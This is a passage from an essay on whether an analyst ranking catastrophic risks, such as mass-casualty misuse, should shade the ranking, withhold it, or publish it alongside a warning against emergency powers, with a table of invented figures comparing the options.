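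An analyst who alters a ranking to protect democracy also takes a decision away from voters, who cannot weigh a danger against the loss of freedom if the figure they have for the danger is false. The analyst must also predict how politicians will react, which may be harder than estimating the danger. In mid-September, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the federal government to gain the power to block models, but two weeks later the talks had stalled.

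In an extreme case, such as when a dictator is waiting for a pretext, the analyst can decline to publish the ranking or show it only to people who can prepare. Withholding the ranking has drawbacks too, but it doesn't give anyone a false number.

### Publishing the danger with a warning about remedies

The analyst can instead publish the true ranking and state beside it what it does not justify. In the worked example, the statement might read:

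> Mass-casualty misuse is the largest danger under present policy, but this does not justify licensing or emergency powers. On our figures, licensing would do more harm than good unless the probability of misuse over ten years is above 2.8 per cent. We estimate it at 2 per cent, and at that probability resilience does more good than licensing.

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez similarly introduced a resolution in 2019 that called climate change an emergency but stated that this was not a declaration of national emergency under any law that grants special powers. Such wording guards against measures that openDemocracy describes, including plans to expel migrants and wider surveillance in the name of the climate. Congress did not adopt the resolution, so nobody knows whether the wording would have restrained a president.

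The table below compares the three options using the same invented figures as before, on the assumption that the warning prevents most of the increase in the chance of emergency powers.

| What the analyst publishes | Chance of emergency powers | Chance of resilience | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shaded ranking | No change | No change | 0 |
| The true ranking alone | Up 2 points | Up 10 points | −0.2 |
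| The true ranking with a warning | Up 0.5 points | Up 10 points | +0.1 |

The zero for the shaded ranking is generous, because it leaves out any money that readers move to less useful measures. The figure for the warning is the most doubtful, because journalists may report the top danger and leave out the rest. The warning should therefore appear in the ranking's headline and summary, where it is harder to drop. Officials who want emergency powers may still ignore it, but their opponents could quote it against them.

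The warning has to be based on the action ranking and change when that ranking changes. If new evidence raised the probability of A enough to justify licensing, an analyst who kept warning against licensing would be misleading readers about the remedy instead of the danger.

Cremer and Kemp would go further and put proposed remedies before assemblies of ordinary citizens. This could help stop officials from acting alone or in secret. It would do less to prevent strict rules, since Cremer and Kemp note that many people complain the public is already too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.
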